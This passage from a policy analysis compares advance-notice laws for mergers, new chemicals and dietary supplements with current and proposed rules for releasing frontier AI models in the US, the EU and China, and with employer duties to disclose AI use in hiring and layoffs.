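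Many companies never file the required notice, even though a supplement sold without one counts as adulterated and is illegal to sell. FDA's *Policy Regarding Certain New Dietary Ingredients and Dietary Supplements* (2022) estimated that companies had failed to send more than 4,600 required notices, while the agency had received about 1,200 since 1994.

The 4,600 figure seems to be the number of notices that companies owed, including those they sent. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Number of unfiled NDIs is hard to pin down in supplement sector* reports that it goes back to Steve Tave, an FDA official who assumed in 2019 that 90 percent of the products introduced since 1994 needed no notice. If the market grew from 4,000 products to 50,000, the other 10 percent of the added products comes to 4,600. The FDA had received about 1,100 notices by then, so about 3,500, or 76 percent, were missing.

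That share depends heavily on the assumption that 10 percent of new products needed notice. If only 5 percent did, companies should have filed 2,300 notices, and about half were missing. Keeping the 10 percent but using the FDA's high estimate of 80,000 products on the market puts the missing share at about 86 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, but compliance would look good only if it were well below 5 percent.

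The paperwork is unlikely to deter companies from filing. Citeline's *US FDA Adds Shorter NDIN 'Burdens' In 'Program Change,' 'Submissions' Estimate Unchanged* reports that the FDA recently added about five hours to its standard estimate of 20 hours per notice. This presumably leaves out any new safety research. But several companies told the FDA that they had the information ready and were afraid to draw attention to themselves by filing late. A company that has already broken the law may be safer staying silent than confessing, so in 2022 the FDA proposed a 180-day amnesty for late notices.

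The merger agencies deal with this problem more routinely. They generally seek no penalty from a company that failed to file by mistake if it files promptly after discovering the error, explains what happened and has not broken the rule before. They received 31 such late filings in fiscal year 2025.

### Why the results differ

| | Large mergers | New chemicals since 2016 | New dietary ingredients |
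|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mainly deal value | Chemical is new to the market | Ingredient not marketed before October 1994 |
| Waiting period | 30 days | 90 days | 75 days |
| Can the agency extend it? | Yes, with a second request | In effect, since the company must wait for a decision | No |
| If the agency does nothing | The merger may go ahead | Production remains illegal | Sales may begin |
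| Main result | Second requests in 2.1% of deals | Under 10% of reviews on time | Perhaps three-quarters of notices missing |

These three laws differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. But they do show that making it illegal to act without notice isn't enough, since the supplement law does that too. Enforcement also depends on whether an agency can tell that a company owed notice. The FDA can find a supplement on a store shelf, but it can't tell from the label whether anyone sold the ingredient before October 1994. The EPA keeps an inventory of chemicals already in commerce, so it can check whether a chemical is new. The merger agencies learn of deals from the news, competitors, customers and suppliers, and can usually tell from the price whether a deal needed notice.

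Penalties also differ. Companies that merge without notice risk a fine of up to $53,088 a day, or about $19 million for a year. Both the fine and the chance of paying it are high enough to matter to most companies planning a large merger. But the 31 late filings include only companies that came forward, and the number of large mergers that were never reported is unknown.

A power to extend the wait helps an agency concentrate on a few difficult cases. The merger agencies can spend months on 2 percent of deals because they release the rest within 30 days. They also seem to identify the riskier mergers reasonably well. Among the reported hospital mergers that Brand and colleagues studied, those that received a second request had larger price increases than the rest. Because these increases happened despite the longer review, the review did not fully protect patients and insurers.

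Staffing limits what regulators can do with these notices. In fiscal year 2021, the number of deals open to a second request was 68 percent higher than two years earlier, but the agencies issued only 8 percent more second requests. The additional deals may have been less worrying, or the staff may have had no time for them. The EPA's record shows the effect of staffing more clearly, because the law does not let the agency skip the easy cases.

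The content of the notice matters too. The merger agencies can demand more documents if the first form leaves questions open, but they still consider the form inadequate. They introduced a longer version in February 2025, and a federal court struck it down a year later. At the EPA before 2016, more staff would not have made up for safety tests that nobody had run. An AI regulator would similarly need the power to ask for more information, and perhaps to require tests, before extra reviewers could do much good.

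### The cost to harmless products

Waiting periods mostly delay things that turn out to be acceptable. Nearly 98 percent of reviewable mergers in fiscal year 2025 did not lead to a second request for information, but the companies still had to wait unless an agency released them early. In fiscal year 2016, the agencies granted 1,102 of the 1,374 requests for early release. They suspended the practice in February 2021, and from 2022 to 2024 they granted 8 of 2,983. In 2025 they granted 265 of 911. The agencies therefore chose much of the delay for harmless mergers, and could reduce it without a change in the law.

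Releasing deals early also has risks. Among hospital mergers without a second request, Brand and colleagues found larger price increases where the agencies had ended the waiting period early than where it had run in full. They found some evidence that this was because larger hospital systems were more likely to get early release. The agencies may have been releasing the wrong deals early, which better screening could correct.

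Chemical makers face longer and less predictable delays. Of 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, and ten said it had hurt them financially. One spent six weeks fixing computer errors before the EPA accepted its notice as complete and the 90-day review could begin. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check every claim, but the EPA's missed deadlines make the complaints credible.

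Delay can also make people less safe. Six of the manufacturers said that delay favored existing chemicals over new ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and by 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of them. If a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace, each month of review prolongs people's exposure to the older one. One manufacturer proposed that the EPA sort new chemicals by risk and speed up the review of those that look safest. This would make the process more like merger review, where most companies learn within a month that they can go ahead.

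## What current laws and bills require before a powerful AI model is released

No US law in force gives anyone a period to review an AI model before its release comparable to the 30 days that antitrust agencies normally get to review a large merger before it closes. California requires developers to publish a report by the day of release. A federal order invites them to share some models earlier. The main bill in the House of Representatives would keep California's timing. European and Chinese rules come closer to advance notice, though neither sets a minimum number of days between notice and release.

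### Federal orders

The federal government once required companies to report on powerful AI models before releasing them. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (100 trillion trillion). The companies had to describe the training, their protections against theft of the model, and its safety test results. Because they had to report at the training stage, officials could have learned of a model months before customers did. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

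Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities rather than models above a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. Developers can usually predict before training whether a model will pass a compute threshold, but they can't predict the result of a secret test, so the order lets them ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies. Outsiders have no way to check which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the order unless it also had advanced cyber capabilities.

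Under the White House order, participating companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before it goes on sale. If a developer gives access to the government on June 1, a group of power companies on June 11 and the public on July 11, officials have 10 days before the partners get the model and 40 before the public does. The order also promises participating companies confidentiality and nondisclosure protections, so officials who find a danger may not be free to warn everyone exposed to it.

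After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was "studying possibly an executive order" requiring developers to prove such models safe before release. The final order made participation voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the think tank CSIS. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks.

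CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has separate agreements, also voluntary, to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release.

The government can still act against a model without a notice law. CSIS reports that on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But the power to cut off access is most useful when officials learn about a model before people start using it, and export controls don't give them that notice.

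### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy of its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

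The report's required contents depend on the size of the company. Every covered developer must give a website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Only a large developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hospital reading a small developer's report might therefore learn that a powerful model has been released and which languages it supports, but not whether it can break into medical records.

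The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so the law has no fine for a smaller company that publishes nothing. The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any company that could owe it.

A fine of that size may be enough to make developers publish a report, because writing one costs little. It would be much less effective at enforcing a waiting period. If a law made developers wait 30 days and fined them $1 million for releasing early, a company that lost more than about $33,000 a day from the delay would save money by paying the fine.

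SB 53 requires even less for internal deployment. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The developer need not name the model in the summary or say when staff began using it.

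These summaries could still give the state some warning of a public release. If a company assesses a new model in January, uses it internally from February and sells it in June, the summary due at the end of March would reach the state about two months before the sale. If it finishes the assessment in April and releases the model in May, the next summary might come in June, after the release. The hospital would not see the summaries, because the state must restrict them to staff who need them and they are exempt from its public records law.

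*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Advance warning was never the law's main purpose. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature overhauled it the next spring. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely mirrors the other two. All three laws require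 developers to publish information about their safety practices and to report serious incidents to the state. None requires a developer to wait between telling the state about a model and releasing it.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats the three state laws as a set in which California contributes transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois an audit. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the Illinois audits are annual and check whether a large developer complies with its obligations. An audit in December may find that a company skipped a safety test before a release in February. This could deter the company from skipping the next test, but it comes too late for anyone who needed to prepare for the February release.

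Earlier versions of these laws would have required more. CSIS recounts that California's legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. A similar duty in New York's bill met fierce opposition and was also removed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement.

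### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its rules for frontier models closely track the three state laws. The draft also proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and included a separate provision on layoffs.

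The following month the sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, the same timing as in California. The report would have to cover any risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework.

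The bill's penalties are tougher than California's. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so a developer that published its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. Small developers could be fined too. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the bill's confidential reports.

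Large developers would also need a current registration statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would list the company's owners, addresses and three contact people, which would settle in advance some of the arguments about corporate structure that have delayed WARN Act lawsuits. But it need not mention any particular model, and a company would generally renew it once a year, so the government wouldn't learn from it that a release was coming.

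The bill copies California's requirement for quarterly summaries on internal use, except that the summaries would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Under Secretary would have to agree to any different schedule.

Under the bill, outside inspectors would give the government its best chance of getting early information. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organization and give it access to records, staff and systems. The organization would cover internal use as well as releases, and would report to the government at least every six months. If new capabilities showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the organization would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

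An inspector already examining an unreleased model could alert the government before its release. But the bill does not require the developer to show the inspector every new model by a set date. If the inspector first hears of a model on the day it goes on sale, the seven-day and 72-hour limits start too late to give the government advance notice.

The Secretary could then suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation was willful. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but the developer would not have to notify the government before releasing a model.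 The Secretary would therefore often be acting after the public already had the model, whereas the merger agencies can stop a deal before it closes, largely because companies have to tell them about it first.

The bill would also make it harder for states to fill this gap. It would forbid them to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including disclosures to a state about a model's capabilities or deployment that relate to catastrophic risk. A state law requiring 30 days' notice of a dangerous model would probably be banned. States could still regulate businesses that use AI systems, so they could require employers to tell workers about automation.

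Congress has not passed any of these proposals. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 15, no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power could amount to an approval regime if developers had to submit models before release, or to something like the emergency orders if they did not.

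### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it.

For the largest models, this should give the Commission plenty of warning. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 100 days passes 10²⁵ operations on day 2. Even if the two weeks start only then, the company must notify the Commission by day 16, 84 days before training ends. Companies usually know from the start how much computing they will use, in which case the notice is due even earlier.

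The duty can also fail to give any warning. A company might plan to stay just under the threshold, then decide to do extra training that takes the model over it. If the company releases the model a week later, the notice may not be due until a week after the release. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold but need not give a release date, so a regulator could know about a model for months and still be surprised by its launch.

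Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. The report gives the Office more information but no guaranteed time to review it before release. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million in California.

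China has the strongest control over a public launch. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. This can work like an approval regime, because a provider may have to wait if there are problems with its filing. The lead time is as long as the process takes, and it mainly benefits the regulator. The measures do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally.

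### Which duties guarantee lead time

The following table sets out the rules now in force, along with the voluntary ones and the FRONTIER Act.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Lead time before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Advanced cyber capability, under a classified threshold | Federal agencies | Access to the model | 0 to 30 days before release to partners | None |
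| California SB 53 (in force) | Deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations | The public | Basic facts; risk summaries from large developers | None | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | The public and the state | Safety practices and incidents; audits in Illinois | None | Civil fines |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations | The public | Basic facts and risk assessments | None | $1 million per violation per day |
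| EU AI Act (in force) | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Often months, but no minimum | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Release of a model with systemic risk | EU AI Office | Risks and safeguards | None | None of its own |
| China's interim measures (in force) | Public launch of a service that could shape opinion | Internet regulator | Security assessment and algorithm filing | As long as the process takes | Orders to correct or suspend the service |

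Unlike the WARN Act, none of these rules sets a date before the event by which particular people must be notified. China's measures ensure that a regulator learns of a release beforehand. The EU's notice requirement usually does the same for very large models because they take so long to train, but it would do so less reliably if companies learned to train them in days. In the United States, any lead time is up to the developer.

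The laws also don't require advance notice to most of the people who could use it. Early notice goes only to a government, and public notice can come as late as the day of release. Hospitals and software maintainers would get advance notice only if a regulator or developer decided to pass it on. Executive Order 14409 at least provides for this by letting the government help choose which trusted partners get a model early.

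### Models that the thresholds miss

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows how many operations it used in training. But the threshold measures only the amount of computation, and a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Through a technique called distillation, a company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the computation.

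Suppose a model is trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and is very good at finding software flaws. Its developer would have no obligations under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because the model falls below their threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, because the EU's threshold is lower. If the model were trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, it would fall below the EU's automatic threshold too, but the Commission could still designate it if it decided that the model posed a systemic risk. Executive Order 14409 could cover the model at any size if the developer chose to take part.

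Thresholds also become outdated. From 2027, SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year, though the legislature would have to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation, which would keep ordinary models exempt as computing gets cheaper. The Under Secretary could not lower it, even if dangerous abilities came to need less computing.

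Revenue thresholds also exempt developers with powerful models but low sales. In California, a company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations only has to publish the basic facts, and does not have to send summaries about internal use. The FRONTIER Act is meant to cover well-funded newcomers by counting spending too, but a developer counts as large only if, over three years, it has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development.

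A startup that has spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would therefore not count as large. This matters most for internal deployment. A company that uses its best model only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research, may have little revenue because it isn't selling the model. The bill would not require summaries from such a company, even though nobody outside it could notice the risk. If the company belonged to a richer corporate group, the group's revenue would count, and the company would probably have to report.

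*Trust but Verify* reports that California has not yet settled which companies SB 53 should cover. Revenue thresholds are useful because safety reports cost small firms proportionally more. But a threshold meant to limit paperwork is a poor measure of danger, and a notice giving only a model's name, abilities and release date would cost even a startup very little.

### Staged, fine-tuned and open-weight releases

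Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving an outsider the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. A developer that releases a model in stages may therefore have to publish its report at the first stage. Anthropic's early partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, which seems to count as deployment. If a developer publishes its report when the first partners get a model and releases the model to everyone two months later, the rest of the public has two months' warning.

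The developer decides how long that gap is and can sometimes avoid it. A bank that tries out a model on its fraud cases and sends back comments is both using and evaluating it, so the developer could argue that evaluation is the main purpose and no report is due yet.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that shares a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could delay publishing the report until the first release not covered by those obligations. It would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time it shares the model. This is the only provision in the bill that would require a developer to tell the government about a model before most people could use it, though the developer could release the model publicly the next day.

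Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can bring a model over the threshold. SB 53 counts both the original training and the developer's later changes, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations crosses the threshold after another 3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model already above the threshold may also create a version that needs its own report. SB 53 requires a new report only for a substantially modified version, and a large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer could improve a model through many small updates and conclude that none of them qualified. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write the criteria.

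Companies that fine-tune someone else's model seem to fall outside both texts. Suppose a startup takes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²² of its own to make it better at hacking. The model is above the threshold, but the definitions of a frontier developer appear to require that the company itself used that much computing, and the startup used far less. The original developer wouldn't owe a new report either, since it didn't make the change.

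An open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that make it up) so that anyone can download and run it, clearly counts as deployment if the model is new. SB 53 is less clear about a developer that publishes the weights of a model customers have already used for months through a paid service. The model itself has not changed, so it may be neither new nor substantially modified, and the developer could argue that it owes no further report. Yet people who download the weights can remove safeguards that the paid service kept in place. The FRONTIER Act addresses this case by listing the release of weights among the changes that count as a substantial modification when they call for a new risk assessment.

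Its emergency orders would be less effective after such a release. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and has no connection to the developer could apparently keep using them.

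## What happened when employers had to give notice of AI use

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell job candidates about certain hiring software at least 10 business days before using it. New York State asks employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed, and Canada requires some employers to warn unions 120 days before introducing new technology. These rules apply to employers that use a system, whereas a law on frontier models would apply mainly to developers. But they give some idea of how employers respond when they have to disclose AI or automation.

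### New York City's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as a program that scores résumés, to help choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must notify candidates, have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and post the results on its website.

Candidates can do little with the ten days. They can decide not to apply, or ask for a human review, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, such as one on disability. A candidate may not get the ten days at all, because city rules let an employer post the notice on its careers page instead of writing to each candidate, and the period runs from the day the notice goes up. If the notice has been up since January, the software can score a June applicant on the day they apply. Local Law 144 in effect lets employers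 keep a routine notice always in force, which the WARN Act's regulations forbid.

*Null Compliance* (2024) counted how many employers were visibly obeying the law in October and November 2023. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

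Despite these low figures, the other employers may have complied with the law, because the duty depends on how an employer uses its software. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two retailers use the same résumé scorer. One interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and the other gives the scores to a recruiter who weighs experience more heavily. Only the first owes candidates a notice, but the two retailers' websites look the same. Each retailer also decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the scorer.

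*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. The employer may:

- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have done an audit and kept it private;
- have sent its notices by mail or email;
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these are lawful, and an outsider can't tell which applies. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring software comparable to the one the GAO had for mass layoffs, and it does not collect the audits in one place.

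The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers were avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The duty may have changed what some employers did without giving candidates much information. Whether avoiding the tools helped candidates depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer.

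Employers that use a covered tool have a reason to keep a bad audit private. Auditors report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects members of different groups. If it passes 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so publishing such a ratio could lead to a lawsuit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Chemical makers faced a similar incentive when the EPA required them to hand over any safety tests they had already run.

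In a later search, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find as of early November 2024. They found 44 reports, more than had been found before, but these covered only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Some Fortune 500 companies may not hire in New York City or use a covered tool, so this figure, like the earlier ones, is not a compliance rate.

### The audit of the city's enforcement

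New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. Job candidates who receive no notice are unlikely to know they have anything to complain about. When *Null Compliance* appeared, its researchers knew of no complaints.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's help line. Employsome, a site about employment services, reports that 75 percent of the calls went wrong.

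According to the Comptroller's newsletter, copied on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An enforcement agency most needs to find those employers. The auditors identified only possible violations, but even if half of them were lawful, the department would still have missed most of the rest.

The fines are too small to make up for the low chance of being caught. The maximum is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 for a year. If the city catches one violation in 17 and always imposes the maximum, an employer that gives no notice would pay about $32,000 a year on average. The chance of a fine is probably lower for employers that the city never reviews. An employer with a poor audit result might reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fine.

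The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More active checks would help, but it would still be unclear which tools the law covers. A law that required AI developers to give notice of public releases would avoid that problem, and a central register would make missing notices easier to spot.

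### The automation question on New York's layoff form

New York State's layoff-notice law requires 90 days' notice and applies to smaller layoffs than the federal WARN Act. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state labor department to collect more information from employers that file notices. That March, the department added a checkbox to the form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology.

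A little more than a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices but none had ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (May 2026). Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) still reported none in early December, but did not update the number of filings.

One explanation is that automation did not cause these layoffs. If every employer had answered accurately, a count of zero would be good evidence that it caused few of them. If automation had contributed to 2 percent of 160 layoffs, the chance that no employer would report it would be only about 4 percent. At 1 percent, the chance would be 20 percent. In an August 2026 survey by the New York Fed (2026), only 4 percent of service firms reported layoffs when asked how adopting AI had changed their workforce. That suggests such layoffs are uncommon but do happen, and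 many may be too small to require notice, since the state requires it only when an employer lays off at least 25 people. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a nurses' union blamed an AI system for 12 layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx.

Employers cite AI more often in public announcements. Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total. If the same share of New York's filers had cited AI, about 34 of the 160 would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough because Challenger counts jobs, not employers, so a few very large cuts could account for much of the 21 percent. Employers may also exaggerate AI's role. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59 percent admitted emphasizing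 AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". *SB 951* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites that survey as a reason to be careful with such figures.

Employers might also be avoiding the answer. *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points to the reputational damage a company could suffer by saying it was replacing people with AI. This seems at odds with the survey of hiring managers, but investors may welcome a story about efficiency that laid-off workers and state officials would resent. Answering yes might also look expensive. The governor's original proposal, as described in SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, would have required an employer that laid people off because of AI to give them access to training.

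The question may be unclear to employers. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory, but the legislature never added it to the law, and National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether they can skip it. They may also not know whether AI has to be the only cause of the layoffs or just one of them. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An insurer that lost money last year, for example, might also find that its claims staff can handle more cases with an AI assistant. If it laid off 60 of them, it could honestly give economic circumstances as the reason.

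Most employers that left the box blank probably had no AI use to report, but so many employers cite AI in public that this is unlikely to explain every blank. Because the question is unclear, an employer that would rather not mention AI can easily choose another reason that is partly true. The state cannot tell from the form which employers avoided the question and which were confused by it.

### Notice to unions before new technology arrives

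Canadian law requires notice earlier, when an employer plans to introduce the technology. Parliament added technological-change rules to the Canada Labour Code in the early 1970s, after a dispute over changes at the national railway. They cover only employers with a union contract in federally regulated industries, such as banking, airlines, railways and telephone service. Most Canadians work under provincial law, though some provinces have similar rules.

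An employer must notify the union at least 120 days before a technological change that is likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a significant number of union members. The notice must describe the change, give its date, estimate the number and type of employees it will affect, and explain the likely effects on them. The union can ask for more detail, including the reasons for the change.

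The union then has 30 days to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board, a labor tribunal, for permission to reopen negotiations mid-contract. The union might seek retraining, severance or a slower schedule. Once it applies, the employer cannot go ahead until the Board refuses permission, the two sides agree, or they have bargained long enough for a strike or lockout to be legal. The union can therefore extend the waiting period that begins with the notice, much as an antitrust agency can extend the waiting period before a merger.

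The penalty for not giving notice is also stronger than under the WARN Act, which in practice lets American employers pay instead of giving notice. If a Canadian employer gives no notice, the Board can suspend the technological change for up to 120 days and order the employer to take displaced workers back and repay their lost wages.

The rules have large gaps. A union contract can replace them with its own procedure, or opt out of them if it has other provisions to help affected workers adjust. The Code defines technological change as new equipment or material of a different kind, together with a related change in how the employer operates. A bank's purchase of robots to sort checks clearly meets this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers an AI agent that a supplier adds to the bank's call-center software in a routine update.

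Little is known about how well the rules work. Under the Code, employers give notice to the union, not to a public register, so outsiders cannot count the notices or compare them with the changes employers made. Outsiders learn of disputes mainly when a union applies to the Board, and few disputes have led to published rulings. Unions and employers may be settling most cases under their own contracts, or employers may seldom decide that a change affects enough people to require notice.

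Some American unions have negotiated a similar right. The letter carriers' contract requires the US Postal Service to give the national union at least 90 days' notice before installing major new machinery, and notice as far ahead as practicable of other technological changes that affect jobs. The contract also gives current employees access to the new jobs, with training, and protects the pay grade of those the Service cannot place at the same level. A union can use such a notice better than a job candidate can because it has staff who can interpret the notice and a contract it can enforce through arbitration. But only its members' employer has to notify it.

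### Bills that add AI to layoff notices

Most of the recent American proposals would make employers disclose more about layoffs they already have to announce. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would amend the WARN Act to cover layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor". According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), the employer would have to say so in its notice and describe the AI and how the company used it. It would also have to estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI and list any steps it took to retrain the workers first.

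The draft would protect employers who estimated the percentages in good faith but got them wrong. It would also give the Secretary of Labor 300 days to issue guidance on how to decide whether AI was a substantial factor. That guidance would fix one weakness of New York's checkbox. It would do less to prevent avoidance, because only the employer knows why it chose those jobs.

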